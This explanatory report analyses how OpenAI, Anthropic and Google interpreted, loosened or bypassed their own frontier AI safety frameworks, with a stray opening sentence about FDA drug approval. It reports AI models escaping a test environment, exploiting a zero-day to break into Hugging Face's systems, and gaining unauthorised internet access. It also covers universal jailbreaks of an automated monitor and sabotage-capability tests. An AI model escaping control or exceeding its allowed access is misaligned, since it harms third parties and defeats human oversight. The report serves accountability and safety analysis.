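The law of December 2022 addresses the timing and withdrawal problems by letting the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and by giving the agency a faster procedure for withdrawal. But the FDA can still grant accelerated approval to a drug whose trial hasn't begun. Officials will have to insist on the trial while patients are asking for the drug, when it is hardest to refuse.

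## OpenAI in 2026: a safeguard requirement read as not applicable

In February 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, decided that one of its own safety requirements did not apply to a model it was releasing. The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, writes and runs computer code, and it was the first that OpenAI treated as having a dangerous level of hacking ability. The company's published rules appeared to require extra protection when staff used such a model inside the company. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the rule to cover only models that could also work for long periods without human direction.

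### The gate for High models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of 15 April 2025, sets safeguard requirements for three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

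In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice.

An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and planned safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The company's board can reverse that decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The group can object to a release but can't refuse one, so it is not an independent authority.

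### A condition in one column but not the next

The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model acting against its developers' intentions, such as by deceiving them or getting around their controls. Four passages of the framework are relevant to the dispute.

| Passage | What it provides | Mention of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of a High cyber model | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls could compromise its ability to manage every other risk | Yes |
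| Safeguards for a High cyber model | OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" | No |
| Response to long-range autonomy, in a separate table of abilities under study | If a model is High or Critical in any category, OpenAI requires a report on its misalignment safeguards | It is the subject of the entry |
| Ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient | OpenAI can support one or more of five claims, including that the model lacks autonomous ability | Yes, as something to demonstrate |

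OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose. The safeguards column is next to the risk column, and its heading says the safeguards are specific to those risks. The only misalignment risk in the cyber row arises when a model has both long-range autonomy and hacking skill. If the model can't carry out a long plan by itself, there is little risk for the safeguard to reduce.

The plain reading fits the words better because OpenAI could have added autonomy to the conditions in the safeguards column. That column already limits protection against misuse to external deployment, and protection against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment. An outside review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, read cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards.

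The separate rule on autonomy also counts somewhat against OpenAI. If a model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category already needs a misalignment report, then a cyber rule with the same condition mostly repeats that rule, although the separate table lists only "potential" responses and asks for a report, while the cyber row requires the safeguards themselves. The separate rule makes more sense as a response to long-range autonomy, the ability it is listed under, than read literally as requiring a report for every High model. OpenAI had been treating models as High in biology since July 2025, so under the literal reading all of them would have needed a report.

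The passage on the five claims is the hardest for OpenAI to explain. It lists lack of autonomy as a claim the company can make when arguing that its safeguards are sufficient, and suggests proving it with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Under the plain reading, OpenAI therefore has to show in a report that the model lacks autonomy, while under its own reading it can skip the report unless it has reason to think the model is autonomous. This difference in the burden of proof matters most when nobody has a good test for autonomy.

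### What OpenAI knew about autonomy

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model on 5 February, acknowledged that the company had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. OpenAI was also monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and wrote that this would not prevent harm in the way that a report on internal deployment would require.

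So OpenAI could not have shown a lack of autonomy in the way its framework suggests, and its monitoring was too weak to replace that evidence. It might still have passed under the plain reading, because the framework accepts other claims, such as that the model reliably follows instructions or that restricted permissions leave it unable to do serious damage. The system card contains some material to support such claims, including signs from monitoring that the model had a low tendency to misbehave, but OpenAI did not assemble it into a case for internal use.

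The evidence about autonomy was mixed. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, the model completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult problems after tens of hours of analysis.

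Other results pointed the other way. The model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios that Irregular, a security company, used to test planning and recovery from errors. In Irregular's other tests, it often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to. It also failed some of the hardest scenarios on OpenAI's simulated networks, which lacked the defenders and clutter of real ones.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely misbehaved covertly but was markedly better than GPT-5.2 at sabotaging AI research when told to, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.75. The tasks were short, so they provide little evidence about long-range autonomy. But Apollo warned that these gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do. OpenAI had used such an argument to justify skipping the safeguards.

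OpenAI treated two uncertainties in the same document in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model's hacking ability was High, but it applied the High label because it could not rule that out. It also had no robust way to rule out long-range autonomy, but proceeded as if the model lacked it. If OpenAI had taken the same precaution with autonomy, the misalignment safeguards would have been necessary under both readings of the requirement.

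### Jailbreaks ruled "not blocking"

The same system card reports a ruling on undisputed failures. OpenAI had built an automatic monitor to block dangerous hacking requests and answers. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past such protection for many different requests. They submitted 21. Six worked on all six of OpenAI's sample requests, and another 14 worked on at least four.

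OpenAI judged that these were "not blocking and will be remediated". In a second round, testers found 132 cases where the monitor failed to stop something it should have. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took about ten hours to develop its own universal jailbreak. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of requests that OpenAI had supplied.

The ruling amounts to a conditional pass, because "not blocking" is a severity grade and "will be remediated" is a promise of later work. OpenAI's reasoning was that the monitor was one of several safeguards, and that someone who got past it could still lose their account when investigators noticed. It also thought most attackers would struggle to discover such jailbreaks.

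Those reasons may be sound, but the card gives no number of jailbreaks that would have blocked the release and no date for the repairs. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether the model exceeded it, so it would be unfair to call the ruling relabelling. The lack of a limit also means that almost any result could have passed.

### The complaint under California law

Five days after the release, the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a California law in force since January that requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since its less advanced predecessor had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The group added that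 if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance". A spokesperson said that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the text that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

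The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it could open one without the public knowing. Penalties under the law can reach millions of dollars.

OpenAI's decision was unusually visible for a not-applicable finding, because the company published its interpretation and its doubts about its own tests. The timing is more questionable. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous, and it announced the narrower meaning in the same document as the first High cyber rating, when the rule would have begun to constrain the company. The system card cites no dated draft from 2025, which could have shown that OpenAI had always meant the rule that way.

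The approval was also weak because the people who confirmed that the model lacked autonomy worked for the company that wanted to release it. Nolan described the model as part of OpenAI's effort to regain the lead in AI coding. The framework has a procedure for changing its text, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposal and the leadership decides. Instead of using it, OpenAI put its interpretation in a note and promised to make the meaning more explicit in a future version.

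The finding fits the definition of relabelling even if OpenAI's account of what it originally meant is true, because it removed a requirement without good evidence that the model lacked the ability in question. This does not establish that OpenAI acted in bad faith. The risk column gives real support to its reading, and a company can write an ambiguous rule by accident.

### A new framework for the law

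On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes it as the company's framework under the California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice for AI. The document does not identify an earlier framework under the California law. In February, the Midas Project had assumed that the Preparedness Framework served that purpose. In the response that Nolan reported, OpenAI argued about what the Preparedness Framework meant and did not claim that a different document applied.

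The change matters because the new document contains different promises from the old one. It repeats the definition of a Critical cyber model almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3", but drops the instruction to "halt further development". OpenAI promises in it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The document covers models OpenAI has deployed externally, and internal ones only "in some cases". It has no counterpart to the disputed line about safeguards for internal use of High cyber models.

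OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. There is an ordinary explanation for keeping the new framework separate, since a company that has to satisfy regulators in California and Europe may want one document written for them. The new framework also requires OpenAI to publish any material update, with a justification, within 30 days, which it did not have to do when it reinterpreted the Preparedness Framework.

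OpenAI's strongest promises are now in a document that it does not name as its framework under SB 53. This would probably make it harder for a regulator to penalise OpenAI for breaking a promise to halt development, although the law's ban on misleading statements might still apply.

### Hugging Face and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. During the escape, they exploited a "zero-day", a flaw unknown to the software's makers.

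Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, returned to the February argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had excused from the safeguards because, it said, the model could not work alone for long. Johnston said the model behind the break-in clearly could work alone for long, and asked where the safeguards were this time.

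The question was fair, but the answer does not show who was right in February, because the models that escaped were later and more capable. They also escaped during an evaluation, while the disputed safeguards were for large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could have complied with the plain reading and still left the evaluation unprotected. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody had been monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated it.

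The break-in also raised the question of whether the models were Critical. A cyber model reaches that threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-day flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

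Calvin thought the internal model looked "awfully like" it had met the standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston also thought that a plain reading covered the models, but he said OpenAI might be able to avoid that conclusion because the flaws the models used might not have included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker control of an operating system's core.

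That objection affects only the condition about zero-day flaws. A model could meet the condition about new strategies without finding a flaw of every severity. The models had reached Hugging Face without step-by-step direction. It is less clear whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target or whether the strategy was new, and the framework defines neither term.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August it said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. It did not name the more capable of the two models, so that model's grade is unclear.

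### From "halt" to selective pauses

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. The company soon had to apply this rule to another model, Astra, which it said had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The table shows what OpenAI stopped and restarted that summer.

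| Date | What OpenAI reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its models had breached Hugging Face | Paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored them case by case |
| 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Paused Astra work that did not yet meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Many research systems still needed stronger isolation | Said it had paused training of models intended for release for two weeks; kept its largest planned training run on hold |
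| 28 August | New requirements were in place for the large run | Restarted it |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, with sufficient safeguards | Judged it fit for release; kept some smaller experiments on hold |

The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run.

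Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. Astra's development slowed but did not fully stop. In February, OpenAI had treated a model as High because it could not rule High out. If it had applied the same precaution to the Critical threshold on 7 August, the word "halt" would seem to cover all of Astra's development until the standard existed.

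The clause requires only that OpenAI have "specified" the safeguards, which gives the company a possible defence. The security controls it announced on 7 August could count as that specification, in which case each piece of work only had to wait until it met those controls. Outsiders can't check this properly because the framework sets out safeguards in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September without having published an update.

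Still, this was a much better decision than February's. OpenAI gave its own product the stricter grade, and it had new evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests without production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran these tests, and a model that makes no attempt in a simulation may behave differently elsewhere, but the tests do address the danger exposed in July.

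OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The company later replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Detecting a known incident is easier than detecting a new one, but the result makes it harder to dismiss the missing monitoring as a technicality.

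### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* noted that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI wanted the revision to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment, and said it intended to involve outside organisations.

No new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the line about internal deployment that OpenAI called ambiguous in February had not changed. OpenAI was still using the thresholds. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI released a specialised hacking model to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical.

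It is also disputed who was responsible for the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. A reorganisation would not by itself weaken the rules, but revising them requires people who know what the old text meant and can object when a colleague proposes a convenient reading.

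### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release held back

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited access to the internet. This time the monitoring was running, and it flagged the breach within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

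OpenAI also held back a later version of Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, gives the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI could have called the shortfall "not blocking" and promised a repair, as it had with February's jailbreaks.

According to the same post, OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In February, OpenAI had said that its rules did not require protection of this general kind, although the disputed line of the Preparedness Framework called for it.

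Since then, OpenAI had seen its own models attack another company and had come under much closer scrutiny. It had also already judged the original Astra fit for release, so delaying a successor probably hurt it less than delaying GPT-5.3-Codex would have when it was trying to catch up in coding. These circumstances may explain the decision as well as any new procedure does. If OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will need to know which standard the model had not met, and by how much, to tell whether the company changed the model or the standard.

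## Anthropic and Google: rules changed before release and a model called experimental

OpenAI kept its disputed rule but announced a narrower meaning for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rewritten its rules several times. In May 2025 it loosened a security requirement eight days before releasing the first model it applied that requirement to. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without changing a rule. It called the model "experimental" and published a safety report weeks later.

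### How Anthropic's policy works

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the 2025 versions, each capability threshold has matching safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For example, a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must then apply ASL-3, which has one standard against misuse and another against theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without Anthropic's protections.

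If Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. Anthropic promises to publish each new version, with a log of the changes, before it takes effect. These rules make a secret amendment difficult, but the company can still change a requirement just before a release, without new evidence about risk.

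Anthropic made its first major revision in October 2024, after missing some requirements. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that its tests in one field were not designed to establish a safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the deadline to six months and dropped the numerical margin. Although Anthropic changed both requirements after missing them, it disclosed the misses and gave its reasons, including that the short deadline had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones, so readers could judge the changes for themselves.

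### A security rule changed eight days before release

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply the stricter ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model, whether or not tests had shown they were necessary. That model, Claude Opus 4, was released on 22 May 2025. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model was over the threshold for ASL-3 but could not rule it out.

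Anthropic said in its announcement that the new protections included more than 100 security controls, among them a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, which makes it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

On 14 May, however, Anthropic had changed a footnote about insiders, meaning employees who might steal the weights. The table compares versions 2.1 and 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025).

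| | Version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promised | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Whom it excluded | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Who counts as basic | No such category | Someone without persistent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights" |
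| Who counts as sophisticated | No definition | Someone who has persistent access to those systems or can request temporary access |

Version 2.2 defines "sophisticated" by an employee's access, so even a junior engineer who can request an hour on the right system is a sophisticated insider. An employee who can request access but doesn't currently have it seems to fit both definitions. Anthropic did not say which systems it meant or how many people could access them.

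Anthropic called this a minor revision and gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For the weapons threshold, it said the threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. They were more likely to get access through a universal jailbreak than through theft, so the few employees capable of stealing the model did not change the risk much. For the threshold on automated AI research, it said the main danger was a model sabotaging the company from within, which requires no theft.

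Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed both reasons the day after the release. He thought the exclusion might cover a high proportion of technical staff. The policy still required Anthropic to be well protected against criminal groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. Greenblatt doubted that this was possible while excluding the employees with the most useful accounts. He also noted that ASL-3 security would have to suffice until a model reached the next threshold. By then, models might be valuable enough for rivals or states to steal, and a thief could use one to speed up AI research.

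Greenblatt had some sympathy for the argument about weapons and said other companies had made weaker security commitments. His objection is stronger for AI research. A model that can do a researcher's job is dangerous in the hands of a reckless competitor even if it never sabotages anyone, and Anthropic's explanation did not address that.

### Was Anthropic in breach before the change?

Greenblatt also suspected that the company had been breaking its policy before 14 May. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. If its security already met the old standard, it had little reason to lower the standard. If its security did not, it may have been out of compliance from the day it reached that conclusion about Opus 4 until the amendment. He listed several innocent explanations:

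- Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep.
- It may have deleted all copies of the weights outside secure storage until the rule changed.
- A late security assessment may have found a gap, which the company then covered with temporary measures.
- Anthropic may have decided that it could not rule out ASL-3 only after 14 May. Greenblatt hoped not, since this would mean that it had made the decision in the last eight days before release. Delaying the tests until the rule was easier would have been worse still.

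The policy makes the first and third explanations quite plausible. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 immediately, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. They had to tell the board and the Trust but not the public. Anthropic could therefore have complied throughout without outsiders being able to tell.

Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Under its policy, that was enough to make the safeguards compulsory, so describing ASL-3 as a precaution does not answer Greenblatt's question. A decision record would do so if it gave the date Anthropic reached that conclusion and the state of its security that day.

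No public evidence shows that Opus 4 failed the old security standard, so it would be unfair to call the amendment relabelling. But six weeks earlier, Anthropic had kept the stricter wording in version 2.1, when it already knew about the threats it later cited. In explaining the amendment, it did not mention anything it had learned since.

### The promise to define ASL-4 first

In its original policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote, "We commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models." The company could not sensibly specify every future safeguard in 2023, so it promised to stay one level ahead. Fixing the tests in advance would also have stopped it from choosing them after seeing what a model could do.

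Anthropic removed this promise in two steps. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. On 31 March 2025 it dropped the promise itself, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Instead, it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

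On the day of the Opus 4 release, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without having publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the later revision. When Obsolete asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it, the spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time and cited the board's role in approving amendments. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Before the release, the company had concluded that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 safeguards.

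Both sides are partly right, because the 2023 promise had several parts. By May 2025 Anthropic had described the abilities that would require more than ASL-3, including the ability to give a state weapons programme substantial help, and had tested Opus 4 for such abilities. But it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it promised in 2023, and its policy still left information about the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". Without that information, outsiders could not tell how hard it would be for Anthropic to comply if a model did have those abilities.

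Some readers also found the numbering hard to follow, because the AI research threshold AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. ASL-4 security became compulsory at AI R&D-5.

The website's summary of the March 2025 changes did not mention the dropped promise, so readers had to find it in the log at the back of the policy. Dropping the promise was probably the most important change in that version for the company's first ASL-3 model.

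### A changing threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has several times reworded its threshold for automated AI research, which it uses to identify models that could greatly speed up the development of their successors. ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* contains the October 2024 wording, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the latest.

| Version | When a model crosses the threshold |
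|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No research threshold. A model needed ASL-3 if it scored 50% on tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help |
| 2.0, October 2024 | It can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, now separate: the first is AI R&D-4 and the second AI R&D-5 |
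| 3.0, February 2026 | It can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with a clarification that total AI progress must double, and not just researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress doubles compared with earlier trends, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

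In the 2025 versions, Anthropic could rule out both research thresholds with an easier test, by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do those tasks, the company had to test for the thresholds themselves.

This had become difficult by February 2026. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model did so well on most automated tests that they no longer helped to rule out AI R&D-4. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff. None of the 16 participants thought the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

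Anthropic's researchers know better than outsiders what the job involves, but they work for the company that wanted to release the model, and others cannot easily check a survey of their opinions. On 10 February, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that the threshold had been reached was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model that was clearly more capable. It published one for the next model, Opus 4.6, while maintaining that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, because the report covered much of what the threshold would have required, so less depended on the survey. OpenAI was just as unsure about its own model's autonomy that month but had skipped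 a similar safeguard.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold it was struggling to rule out. Version 3 has no test based on an entry-level researcher, but it has a separate category for misaligned models that companies rely on heavily. Anthropic promises to describe these models' abilities, their behaviour and its monitoring in regular reports, so the main safeguard attached to AI R&D-4 remained in another form. But the new research threshold is much further away, because a model could replace a junior employee long before it doubled the pace of the whole field.

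### Doubling compared with what?

The July 2026 revision concerns what to compare progress with. Suppose AI progress has been ninefold a year, a figure the policy uses as an illustration. The supply of computing power then slows so much that progress would fall to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold.

Without AI, progress would be threefold a year, which comes to ninefold over two years. With AI, it is ninefold in one year, so AI has doubled the rate. But the earlier trend was also ninefold a year, and doubling that trend would take 81-fold progress a year. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed when the rate only matches the earlier trend.

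Anthropic says the threshold should catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. If a slowdown elsewhere keeps cancelling out the help from AI, the trend may continue. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but the same model could fall on either side of the line depending on how many chips the industry can buy. If a chip shortage then ended, progress could jump while the safeguards were still at the lower level. The other test, whether models could replace the company's research staff, does not have this problem.

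The wording matters because crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report from which it has removed important information, and because some of its promises to delay development apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic doesn't appear to have declared the threshold crossed under any of the wordings.

Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and suggests that adding earlier or easier thresholds may be sensible. An easier threshold would help most if the company defined it before a model came close to reaching it.

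### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

The 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety requirements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, traces this commitment to the first version of the policy. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic made the commitment conditional.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic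 says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the new version does add several duties:

- The company publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. It says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.
- Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks.
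- If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.
- Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies when several companies are close in capability and at least one lacks strong safety measures, which is when competitive pressure is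 greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Part of the case against this change comes from Anthropic's own 2023 policy. To avoid a "race to the bottom", the company said it would not count other companies' models when judging how much risk its own added. It wrote that the danger posed by others' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" do the same. Version 3 allows Anthropic to go ahead partly because of what other companies are doing, though it does not say that such a risk is acceptable.

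Critics had predicted this. Obsolete reported that an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company had said in 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until companies got close to human-level AI. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post in May 2025, one participant expected that if Anthropic could not meet its own standard, it might loosen the policy substantially and cite other companies' weaker precautions.

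Since at least March 2025, the policy had contained a narrower exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In version 3, it gave up the general promise based on a forecast, without waiting for a competitor to reach that point.

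The pause made the earlier thresholds work as gates. Without it, a failed safety assessment leads to a published explanation and a decision by the people who run the company. The forecast may still be right. A unilateral pause could do little good if others ignored it, and a company that announces in advance that it won't pause is more honest than one that promises to pause and drops the promise when it has to act on it.

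### Timing and evidence

Anthropic dated and explained all of these changes, which was not done for most of the F-35 downgrades. The table shows what Anthropic had already learned when it made the changes.

| Change | What Anthropic already knew | New evidence that the risk was lower |
|---|---|---|
| Longer test interval, October 2024 | It had missed the old deadline by three days | None, though it judged the risk from the delay to be minimal |
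| ASL-4 promise dropped, March 2025 | Its next models might soon need ASL-3 | None; it cited practicality |
| More insiders excluded, May 2025 | Opus 4 was eight days from release; the state of its security is not public | None; it offered a new argument about known threats |
| Entry-level researcher test dropped, February 2026 | It was finding the test hard to rule out | None, but it kept reporting on the risk |
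| Promise to pause dropped, February 2026 | It expected competitors to be less careful | None; it argued that pausing alone might make the world less safe |

The reasons concern practicality, competition or a reinterpretation of existing threats. Some are good reasons for rewriting a rule, but none is a test result showing that a model was safer than the old rule assumed.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the word "experimental"

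Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Paying subscribers and developers got it first, and within days anyone could use it for free. Google did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. Obsolete described this first card as light on details.

In July 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases, covering their abilities, limits and safety evaluations. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which companies should be open about how they assess risks and about the role of outside bodies such as governments. The Seoul text doesn't set a deadline for a report, so people could dispute when one was due.

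In April, Google said that an experimental release was a limited way to collect feedback before the full launch. It said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Calling the release experimental is the same tactic as calling one a "research preview" so that a rule for full releases does not cover it. A real experiment with a few hundred testers might justify a later report, but this model was open to the public, who faced the same risks whatever Google called it.

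In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

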